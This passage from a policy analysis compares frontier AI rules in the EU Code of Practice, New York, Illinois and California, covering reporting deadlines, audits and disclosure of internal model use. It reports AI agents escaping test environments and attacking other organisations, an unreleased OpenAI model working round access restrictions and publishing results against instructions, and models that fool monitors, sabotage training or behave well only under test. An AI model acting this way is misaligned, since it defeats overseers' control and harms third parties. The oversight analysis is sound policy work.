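The first exception does not include the word "materially", so any change to the model rules it out. Suppose a company makes five small improvements between October and April, none of which is large enough to require an update. The company must still report on the combined result. This addresses CDT's concern about frequent small updates.

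The second exception spares companies work on a report that will soon be out of date, but it relies on a forecast. A company whose refresh is due on 25 April could skip it if it expects to launch a better model on 15 May. The Code does not specify when the missed report becomes due if the launch then slips to August. The sensible reading is that the exception ends as soon as the company knows it will miss the one-month window.

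Companies can object that a fixed interval is not based on risk. A model that has caused no trouble for six months may need less attention than one that caused an incident last week, and staff who write routine reports have less time to investigate new dangers. The Code's principle that the detail in reports should be proportionate to the risk gives this view some support. Anthropic's early experience with three-monthly testing also supports it.

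The reply is that the six-month refresh already exempts most low-risk cases. It does not apply to a company's weaker models, models that have not changed, or models whose risks match those of one already assessed. Developers can also reuse the parts of an assessment that are still valid. Risk-based triggers work only if someone notices that the risk has changed, which is least likely when it changes gradually. The reply is stronger than the objection, and six months is not an extreme choice, since Anthropic has adopted the same maximum interval for its Risk Reports.

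### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The third exception rests on a comparison with a "safe reference model". In most cases this is a model that has been through the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Another model is then similarly safe or safer with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

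1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
2. On relevant quick benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the two models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in the risk.

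The developer has to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. If a model qualifies, the developer still has to produce a Model Report and justify the comparison in it, but doesn't have to use outside evaluators for the risks concerned or publish a summary.

Suppose a company trains a model a little further to make it better with spreadsheets. The new version scores the same as the old one on biology, hacking and persuasion. On a test of long tasks done without help, its score rises from 35% to 38%, with a margin of error of one percentage point. The company can probably treat the upgrade as similarly safe for biological weapons and manipulation. But the Code also requires it to consider loss of control, and the gain on the long-task test, which bears on that risk, is larger than the margin of error. The company would have to argue that the three-point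 gain is "minor" and does not materially increase the risk. If this argument fails, it needs outside evaluators for loss of control, and the six-month refresh applies to the whole model.

Suppose the argument succeeds and the company makes three more upgrades of the same size, bringing the final score to 47%. The company could try to use each version as the reference for the next once it had completed the required assessment and the AI Office had received a report on that version. The Code does not expressly require a comparison with the original model, so a series of individually minor gains could escape outside testing. Anthropic's May revision of its own policy created a similar weakness. Requiring developers to compare every version with the last one that outsiders had tested would fix the problem without adding much work.

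The Code also lets developers use any model that was on the market before its publication as a safe reference, even if the model never went through the full assessment, as long as there is no other reasonable ground to doubt its safety. This exemption may have been unavoidable in July 2025, when no Model Reports existed, but it allows developers to compare new models with some whose risks they never had to document under the Code.

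The concept would have helped to settle the dispute over GPT-4.1. If OpenAI had already given the AI Office a Model Report on its stronger reasoning model o3, GPT-4.1's lower scores would have supported a claim to lighter duties. But OpenAI would also have had to check whether GPT-4.1 had weaker safeguards or any new route to harm and put its reasoning in writing, which was nearly all the critics had asked for.

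### What the public sees

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law that applies to the developer requires them. The developer must publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and the safeguards, so it can omit the conditions under which the justification would fail, the random samples and the six-month outlook.

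The measure on public summaries also sets no deadline of its own. A signatory could give the AI Office its report on launch day and publish a summary much later, or argue that the public did not need one. Large developers that offer the same model in California still have to publish a transparency report there by the day of deployment. The two sets of rules complement each other because Californians can at least check that a report exists and European officials can read the evidence behind it.

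Confidentiality lets companies describe weaknesses in their safeguards without revealing them to attackers. But outsiders cannot tell whether a report was late, whether an interim report came first, or how often a developer used the "similarly safe" exemption. The AI Office could publish the dates and type of each report without helping attackers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

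During the preceding year, the AI Office had received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The European Commission prefers to use these talks first. It planned to continue or intensify them after August and to use its formal powers where talks were not enough. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to shape enforcement for years.

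The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information". That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

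Mondaq describes two groups of requests for information. One went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. The other concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some developers received no request because officials had already been in close dialogue with them.

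The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, in July, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. On 9 November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the questions had been sent the previous Friday, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. She confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports, which the Code requires within days for the most serious cases. But the Commission still did not have an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press.

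The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both subjects overlap with the Model Report. A serious incident can require an update to the report, even for a similar model that was not involved, and a model whose reasoning has become less legible is one of the Code's examples under Measure 7.5. The Commission may have asked because the existing reports were incomplete, or simply because officials wanted more detail. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the reports are confidential.

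Critics doubt that the AI Office can check what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They are right that a report can be detailed without being verified. The AI Office has since shown interest in testing models more directly, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

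Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the AI Office enforces definitions that developers partly write themselves, and that nobody compels developers to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Her second point is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must explain the decision to proceed in the Model Report and be able to provide records of other key decisions on request. But her proposal would help the public, which currently sees few of these choices, and would let the AI Office compare companies more easily.

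Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. Deciding whether the Act applies would be difficult, because it exempts some research activities and the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. In October, lawyers were already disputing how far the Act reached, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Code supports a broad reading, since signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before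 release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

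## New York, Illinois and the proposed federal rules

From 1 January 2027, frontier developers must also comply with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It requires the same transparency report as California's SB 53, with the same deadline. New York adds a register of large developers, an office that supervises them and a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law that will require independent audits from 2028. Federal rules could override parts of all three laws.

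### How New York came to copy California

The New York legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but negotiated changes with lawmakers, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The final version uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

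The rewrite removed a useful rule on distillation, the transfer of abilities from a larger model to a smaller one. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the earlier text, under which a smaller model could count as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million on distilling it. The final text does not mention distillation, so a distilled model can now stay below the threshold in New York as well as in California.

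Lawyers and researchers disagree slightly about how closely the California and New York laws match. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says they mandate identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for staff at AI companies, says New York requires more detailed frameworks. The wording of the laws supports METR's guide. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" subjects such as cybersecurity, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A framework that only lists what a company "may" do would be harder to defend under New York's wording.

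On the transparency report, Morrison Foerster is right, and New York also leaves it to large developers to define "substantially modified".

### The disclosure statement

New York's main addition is a disclosure statement. Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer must file a current statement and pay its share of the supervising office's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

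The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts, and identifies its owners. Despite its name, it contains nothing about a model's abilities or risks. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, including people who held such a stake in the previous five years. For publicly traded companies, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if a model changes owner or the information changes materially.

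Registration is still useful for enforcement. SB 53 has no register, so California officials who suspect a company has missed a report must first establish that the law covers that company. In New York, a company that registers has in effect accepted that it is a large frontier developer. The state will also publish a list of registered companies, so journalists and competitors can see which ones are missing.

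The law does not let the office refuse a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous, so registration is not a licence. The fine for not registering is small: the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets it at $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A company that stayed off the register for a year would owe $365,000 in fines, which is less than 0.1% of revenue even for the smallest company covered, plus its unpaid share of the costs.

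Under another part of the law, the attorney general can seek larger penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply if a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, does not report an incident, misleads the public or breaks its own framework. They might also apply to a developer that does not file a disclosure statement, if the statement counts as a required document. The Paypers reports that when the state opened registration, a spokesperson declined to explain how it would pursue companies that did not register.

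### From statute to calendar

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, implements the act. It opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register there by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

DIGIT also sets specific deadlines for duties that the act states in general terms. The act requires large developers to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use "every three months". According to the National Law Review, the department's guidance makes each summary due within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter. The deadlines are therefore 30 April, 30 July, 30 October and 30 January, and the summary for the first quarter under the law should be due on 30 April 2027. A developer can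 ask for a different schedule, but DIGIT has to agree. In California, a developer only has to choose a reasonable schedule and tell the state.

Besides filling in dates, DIGIT can write rules under the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as on what developers disclose after an incident. It is debatable whether this power extends to defining "substantially modified", since the legislature left the method to developers. But DIGIT could plausibly require developers to keep a list of all updates and send it their reasons whenever they decide an update is too small to report. This would address one of the main weaknesses of the California model without a new law. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend changes to definitions.

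Much depends on staffing. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, only in September 2026 (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*), although other officials in the department were already working on the law. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit dedicated to enforcing the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

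New York also has a research centre at Binghamton University that will review companies' frameworks with DIGIT and test advanced models. More than 80 scientists will contribute. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies have disclosed publicly, and the act does not give it access to unreleased models. After a model's launch, the centre could repeat some of the developer's tests and compare the results with the published summary. No agency in California is required to do this.

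### One incident, several clocks

The laws differ most clearly in how quickly a developer must report an incident. In a hypothetical case, a developer finds logs at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 that give it good reason to believe one of its AI agents has escaped its control, broken into a power company's systems and cut off a town's electricity. A patient who depended on a ventilator has died. The developer's engineers confirm the cause on Friday.

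The deadlines below assume that all three regimes cover the model and that every reporting period starts on Monday morning. The California and EU periods come from Kodama and Chen.

| Rule | Recipient | Time allowed | Due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California and New York, if people are still in imminent danger | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 |
| EU Code: serious disruption to critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days | Wednesday 3 March |
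| New York: critical safety incident | DIGIT | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 09:00 |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days | Saturday 6 March |
| EU Code: death of a person | AI Office | 10 days | Thursday 11 March |
| California: critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |

The EU Code also allows 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. This incident falls into several categories, so the developer would be wise to meet the shortest deadline. In New York, the 24-hour warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae.

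California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on Friday, when its engineers confirmed it, which would move the deadline to 20 March. New York's reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that it has, so a slow investigation does not postpone the report.

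A 72-hour deadline seems reasonable for the first report to DIGIT, which needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Three days is very little time to find out how an agent escaped, but the developer can provide this information without knowing the root cause and amend the report later. California's 15-day deadline seems too long for an event that might be repeated elsewhere.

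The EU Code is stricter than New York about follow-up reports. Until an incident is resolved, the developer must send the AI Office an intermediate report at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of the resolution, it must send a final report explaining the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. New York permits an amended report but does not require one, although DIGIT could require one through its rule-making power.

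The states' short deadlines apply to a narrow set of events. In New York, a critical safety incident has to involve one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control over a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

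The last category excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception. California's categories are essentially the same. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, neither state would require the developer to report the theft, but the EU Code would require a report within five days.

An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, with no deaths or injuries and damage well below $1 billion, would most likely meet the definition only if it fit the deception category. Hundreds of agents could break into another company's systems without deceiving their own developer. Lawmakers who want early warnings should widen the definition before they shorten the deadline any further. They could add any serious intrusion by a model into systems that its developer had not authorised it to access, whether or not anyone was harmed.

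### What an auditor can see

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. California's legislature had removed a requirement for third-party audits from SB 53 in 2025. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

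The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits begin a year later. The duty to maintain a safety framework also starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives the same start date for transparency reporting. Developers operating in California and New York will already have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports by then, so the delay mainly affects the audits. Airia, a software vendor, puts the Illinois deadline for incident reports at 72 hours, the same as New York's.

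Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. Developers choose what to include in their transparency reports, but an auditor with access to a company's records can compare its report with what it did. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law includes rules on access and on reporting, retaining and publishing audit results.

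A developer might promise in its framework to test every update for cyberattack skills before launch, and to publish a new report if the score rises by more than five points. If it released eight updates during 2028 and published two reports, anyone reading its website would assume that the other six updates were minor. An auditor could ask for all eight sets of results and check their dates, and might find that one update gained seven points without a report and that another went on sale four days before its tests finished. The auditor could also check whether the developer left bad results out of a summary, and whether the people who approve launches had received those results.

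However, the audit is only as demanding as the framework. A company that follows a vague framework or a weak testing plan could pass while a more ambitious competitor fails.

Annual audits are too slow to prevent a bad launch. If the developer in the example released the untested update in January 2028 and the auditor reviewed the records that December, customers would have been using the update for almost a year. The prospect of an audit might still deter the developer from launching early, especially because Illinois allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business may also hesitate to report violations. Publishing the findings in enough detail gives outsiders a chance to notice this.

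Illinois needs people who understand both frontier models and auditing, and there are few established standards for this work. California's AB 1405 addresses part of this problem through a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help companies and officials find auditors and see who is responsible for an audit, but being listed does not prove that an auditor is competent or independent. For frontier models, requirements on auditors' technical expertise and financial ties to the developer would be more useful than a long registry.

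### One release, several filings

Critics of state regulation object that companies must comply with overlapping laws. Mondaq's article on the final RAISE Act calls New York's law "another unique state standard" and says it is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace differing state rules with federal legislation. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compared the three states' laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026).

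A large developer that launches a new model in 2028 must publish transparency reports under three state laws and, if it has signed the EU Code, give the AI Office a Model Report. During the year it must also send quarterly summaries to California and New York, keep its New York registration current and undergo an audit for Illinois. If something goes wrong, it must follow several sets of incident rules while the same engineers are trying to contain the damage.

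At launch, the developer can publish one system card on its website and comply with both California's law and New York's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois modelled its law largely on the other two, so the same card should need few changes, if any, to comply there. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks they have effectively created a national standard.

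The EU report is different because it includes confidential evidence and a much fuller justification for the launch. A company can still use the same tests for both documents and take the public summaries from the longer EU report, so preparing that one first would probably save the most work.

The burden argument is therefore weak for transparency reports, particularly for companies with revenues above $500 million. It is stronger for incident reporting, because a developer has to learn several definitions, deadlines and reporting channels. The states could fix most of this by agreeing on a common form and letting a developer send it to all of them at once. Until then, a company can meet all the time limits in the table by setting internal deadlines of 24 hours for emergencies and two days for everything else.

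Identical wording can still produce different rules over time. Three attorneys general might disagree about whether a new tool makes a model "substantially modified", and DIGIT might add requirements that the other states lack. Companies will probably follow the strictest interpretation everywhere, since writing a separate system card for each state would take more work than adding a paragraph. This would let one state raise disclosure standards nationwide. People who want more transparency will welcome that, but Americans in other states can't vote in New York, which is the best argument for letting Congress decide.

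### Federal rules and the power to override states

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the law was invalid or persuade Congress to pass a law that overrides it (pre-emption).

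Trump's order had not stopped New York a year later. The state enacted the final version of its RAISE Act three months after he issued the order, opened its portal in November 2026 and set up a team to enforce the law. The National Law Review advised developers to have their filings ready by January.

Industry has also proposed federal rules. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would require public reports on new models, involve outside evaluators and override some state laws. It goes further than the company's July 2025 proposal, which centred on a published framework and a system card. Requiring outside evaluators could fill a gap in the state laws, since a developer can comply with the California and New York laws by reporting that no outsider took part.

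Whether such a bill would improve disclosure depends on which state laws it overrides. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states add to it, or it can forbid states to regulate the subject. If Congress barred all state regulation of frontier models, Illinois could lose its annual audits before the first one took place. Outside evaluators would not fully replace the audits, because they test what a model can do, not whether the company kept its promises.

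New York's law already has a narrower arrangement for incident reports. DIGIT can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to New York's, or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead, as long as it tells DIGIT and sends DIGIT a copy of each report when it reports to the federal authorities. Breaking the federal rule would also violate New York's law. If the federal requirements later became too weak, DIGIT would have to revoke the designation.

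Congress could apply the same principle to the rest of the state laws, overriding a state duty only where a federal duty is at least as strict. A developer would then publish one report under one definition of a substantially modified model, and Illinois could keep its audits until Congress required something comparable. Companies would still face some differences between states, so this would not satisfy anyone who wants complete uniformity. But avoiding duplicate paperwork is a weak reason to pre-empt duties that have no federal equivalent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which considers SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, has good reason to worry about a national law that copies California's reporting requirement and prevents other states from verifying the reports.

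## Disclosure about models used only inside the company

Most of the reports these laws require are due when a developer gives outsiders access to a model. By then, the developer's staff may have been using it for months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The period has since shortened. The evaluation group METR had GPT-5 for three weeks before launch, though OpenAI may have used it for longer, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

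Staff also use models differently than customers do. Internal models often have access to training systems, safety tests, model weights and private code, and employees may work with "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues warn that a model may cause harm without being instructed to, or that an employee may misuse, alter or steal it. Either could lead to a large-scale attack, a copy of the weights outside the company's control, or sabotaged research. Sabotage could be particularly hard to detect because a model that corrupts its successor's training data or code passes the damage on to a later product.

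### A pause that OpenAI chose to report

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what went wrong when a limited group of staff used an unreleased model. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Previous models would stop when they met an access restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case, it published results on a public website although OpenAI had told it to post them only internally. In other cases, each step looked acceptable but the sequence led to something that staff would not have approved.

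OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows an entire session and can interrupt it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account.

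The account is useful to other developers because OpenAI admits that its tests failed and explains how. But it gives no dates for the first use, the pause or the return, and no figures for the number of people with access or the number of failures. Without those figures, readers cannot judge what "considerably more" means. OpenAI also let staff use the model again for weeks before publishing the account, so outsiders had no chance to question the new safeguards first.

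OpenAI probably had no legal duty in the United States to publish any of this. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a third party gets access to the model. California also requires developers to report a model that deceives them, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In at least one case, the model openly stated what it was doing. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework applies to significant internal agents, but the company promises to publish results only for "major deployments".

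### The case against release-day deadlines

A release is a convenient time for disclosure because companies already test their models and write system cards before releasing them. Critics of tying disclosure to releases think this convenience is misleading.

They first argue that if a missing report can hold up a launch, staff will finish it on time whatever its quality, because launches are complicated and companies are in a hurry. Safety researchers may also have to drop more useful work to help. Anthropic's experience supports the concern about quality, since its three-month testing interval led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. But Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that extra time doesn't guarantee a better report. Google had no legal deadline and took 22 days, yet it still published a model card without the model's dangerous-capability results.

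The critics also believe that most of the risk probably comes from internal use. By launch day, the model has already had access to the company's systems, and someone could already have stolen it. They also worry that a rule tied to launches will lead companies and officials to treat the launch as the dangerous moment and everything before it as safe. It is hard to prove that most of the risk is internal, because a public release exposes a model to millions of people, some of whom will try things that no employee would. But their argument holds if a large share of the risk is internal, and developers accept that this share is growing. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally increase as the models become more capable.

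Reports required only at release, however detailed, don't cover models that a company never releases. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. This gap matters little while internal models are only slightly better than public ones, but it would matter a great deal if they were more than a year ahead, measured at the 2025 rate of progress. That could happen if companies became more secretive or if AI sped up their research. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may hold back models that are especially good at AI research to avoid helping competitors. Disclosure duties at release add slightly to this incentive, because a company can avoid them by not releasing the model.

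### Reporting by the calendar

The critics would prefer a report every three months or, failing that, one due about a month after each release. Quarterly reports could also cover unreleased models that are clearly more capable than the public ones, once staff have used them for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, lawmakers could apply this requirement only to models above some absolute level of capability and let companies wait a few months before disclosing the details.

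The critics oppose a deadline on the first day of internal use. They think it would worsen the rush and be hard to define, since companies train and redeploy internal models in increasingly complex ways. Companies would also resist revealing unannounced models.

The one-month version would not have changed much for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google launched the model on 25 March 2025, so its model card of 16 April would have been on time. The dangerous-capability results of 9 May would have been two weeks late, but only if the rule had required the report to include them.

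Under a calendar rule, officials have to judge any new model that appears between two reports by what they know about an older one. This is reasonable if progress is fairly slow and continuous, and if the company's safeguards have enough margin to cover any model it might plausibly train in the next several months, ideally six. Anthropic tried to build such a margin into its early tests but dropped it because nobody could predict how large it should be. A sudden jump in ability, such as the one Anthropic disclosed in Mythos's cyber skills, makes an older model a poor guide whatever the margin.

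Defenders of release triggers can reply that outsiders can see when a model launches. Journalists could compare the date of Gemini's launch with the date of its model card, but only the company knows when its employees began using a model. A quarterly deadline is just as easy to check if the reports are public. If they are confidential, only the agency that should receive them will notice when one is missing.

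Release-day deadlines also give companies a strong reason to finish the report, because they cannot lawfully launch without it. A late quarterly report does not delay a product launch. Lawmakers who choose quarterly reports to avoid rushed work therefore give companies much less reason to do the work at all, and have to make up for that with fines or inspections.

A quarterly report may also be out of date when it is filed, or come after the model has gone on sale. If reports are due every 91 days and staff begin using a new model on a random day, the average wait for the next report is about 45 days. The table gives the chance that a quarterly report covering the model comes before the model's public release. The last column assumes that the company files 30 days after the quarter ends, which is the deadline in New York.

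| Internal use before release | Report due on the last day of the quarter | Report due 30 days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks | 23% | 0% |
| Six weeks | 46% | 13% |
| Six months | 100% | 100% |

Quarterly reports would have worked well for GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for half a year, but they would usually come too late for a model that reaches customers within six weeks. As internal periods become shorter, a release-day report often comes before the quarterly one. The critics are right that a release should not be the only trigger, so lawmakers should keep release-day reports and add a separate duty for models that stay inside the company.

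### What California asks for every quarter

Section 22757.12(d) of California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An explainer by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the duty as periodically sending an assessment, which is more than the law requires.

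The word "any" means that a developer cannot choose which of its assessments to summarise. But the obligation to carry out assessments comes from the developer's published framework, not from section 22757.12(d). The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. A developer that promised one assessment a year could have nothing to summarise in the other three quarters, and the law does not specify whether it would then have to tell the state that.

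The California Legislature also left open what the internal-use summary must contain. A transparency report must summarise assessment results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but the law lists no such contents for the internal-use summary, so one paragraph might be enough. The law does not define "internal use" or "extensively" either. Because the summary concerns only catastrophic risk, a company could leave out failures like those OpenAI described in July if it judged that they could not contribute to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

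Developers also have considerable freedom over timing, because a schedule they set themselves only has to be "reasonable". A company could plausibly defend reporting every four months if the reports were timed to follow its main training runs. An annual report would be much harder to defend, because the law's default is every three months.

The public does not see any of this information. The July bill would have made the assessments public, and Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) still listed an "Internal use assessment publication" in August 2025, before the late amendments that the California State Assembly records. The final law exempts the summaries from public-records requests and tells the office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Legislators justified these limits by arguing that disclosure could threaten public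 safety.

Some secrecy is sensible, but the law allows more than security requires. The office must review developers' incident reports and publish anonymised annual figures about them. It may also forward the reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. None of these provisions mentions internal-use summaries. The office can read the summaries and ask questions, but it has no explicit duty to do so, and Californians may never learn even how many it received. Annual figures on how many companies filed, how many filed late and how many reported a new assessment would not help an attacker.

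A large developer that fails to send a compliant summary faces the same penalty as one that fails to publish a transparency report. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk should also apply to what a company tells the office in confidence, because the ban is not limited to public statements.

### What a report could contain

In 2026, two groups of researchers published proposals for the content that the law leaves open. They disagree about which models to cover. Charnock and colleagues include any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use it. Delaney and colleagues focus on systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released. A system might qualify because it is more capable, has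 fewer safety features, or was trained in a way that makes its intentions harder to check, such as being trained to reason in numbers instead of human language.

The difference would matter if a company allowed its public model to change training code without human review. Charnock and colleagues would clearly want a report. Delaney and colleagues' definition of internal use includes "expanded access", but their three examples of higher-risk systems do not, and they normally consider a single new tool too small a change to require a report. Charnock's definition is better on this point, because the permissions a company gives a model can matter as much as the model's ability.

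Charnock and colleagues divide the information into four categories. Their sample questions include these:

| Category | Questions for the developer |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as cyberattacks? What share of the company's internal inference do they account for? |
| Usage | Which tasks do they perform? Do they generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? |
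| Safety mitigations | What monitoring is in place? Has the company tested whether the model can consistently fool its monitors? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they? |

If a company cannot answer everything, the proposal gives priority to four subjects: the worrying behaviours the company watches for and its planned responses, the differences in capability between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. OpenAI's July account covers the safeguards well and describes the behaviours and the response. It also describes in general terms how the model differed from earlier ones. It does not cover human review of changes to training, the subject most relevant to sabotage.

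Delaney and colleagues ask for a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using the system is acceptably safe. They borrow three headings from criminal investigation:

- **Means:** could the model or employee cause the harm and hide it?
- **Motive:** is the model or employee inclined to do so?
- **Opportunity:** would access controls and monitoring allow it?

A claim that a model lacks the means becomes weaker as models improve. A claim that it lacks the opportunity depends on controls that can fail. OpenAI's restrictions, for example, had seemed adequate partly because earlier models gave up when they met them. A company should therefore regularly attack its own controls. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, because a capable model with wide access will have both means and opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, since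 models sometimes behave well only because they detect a test.

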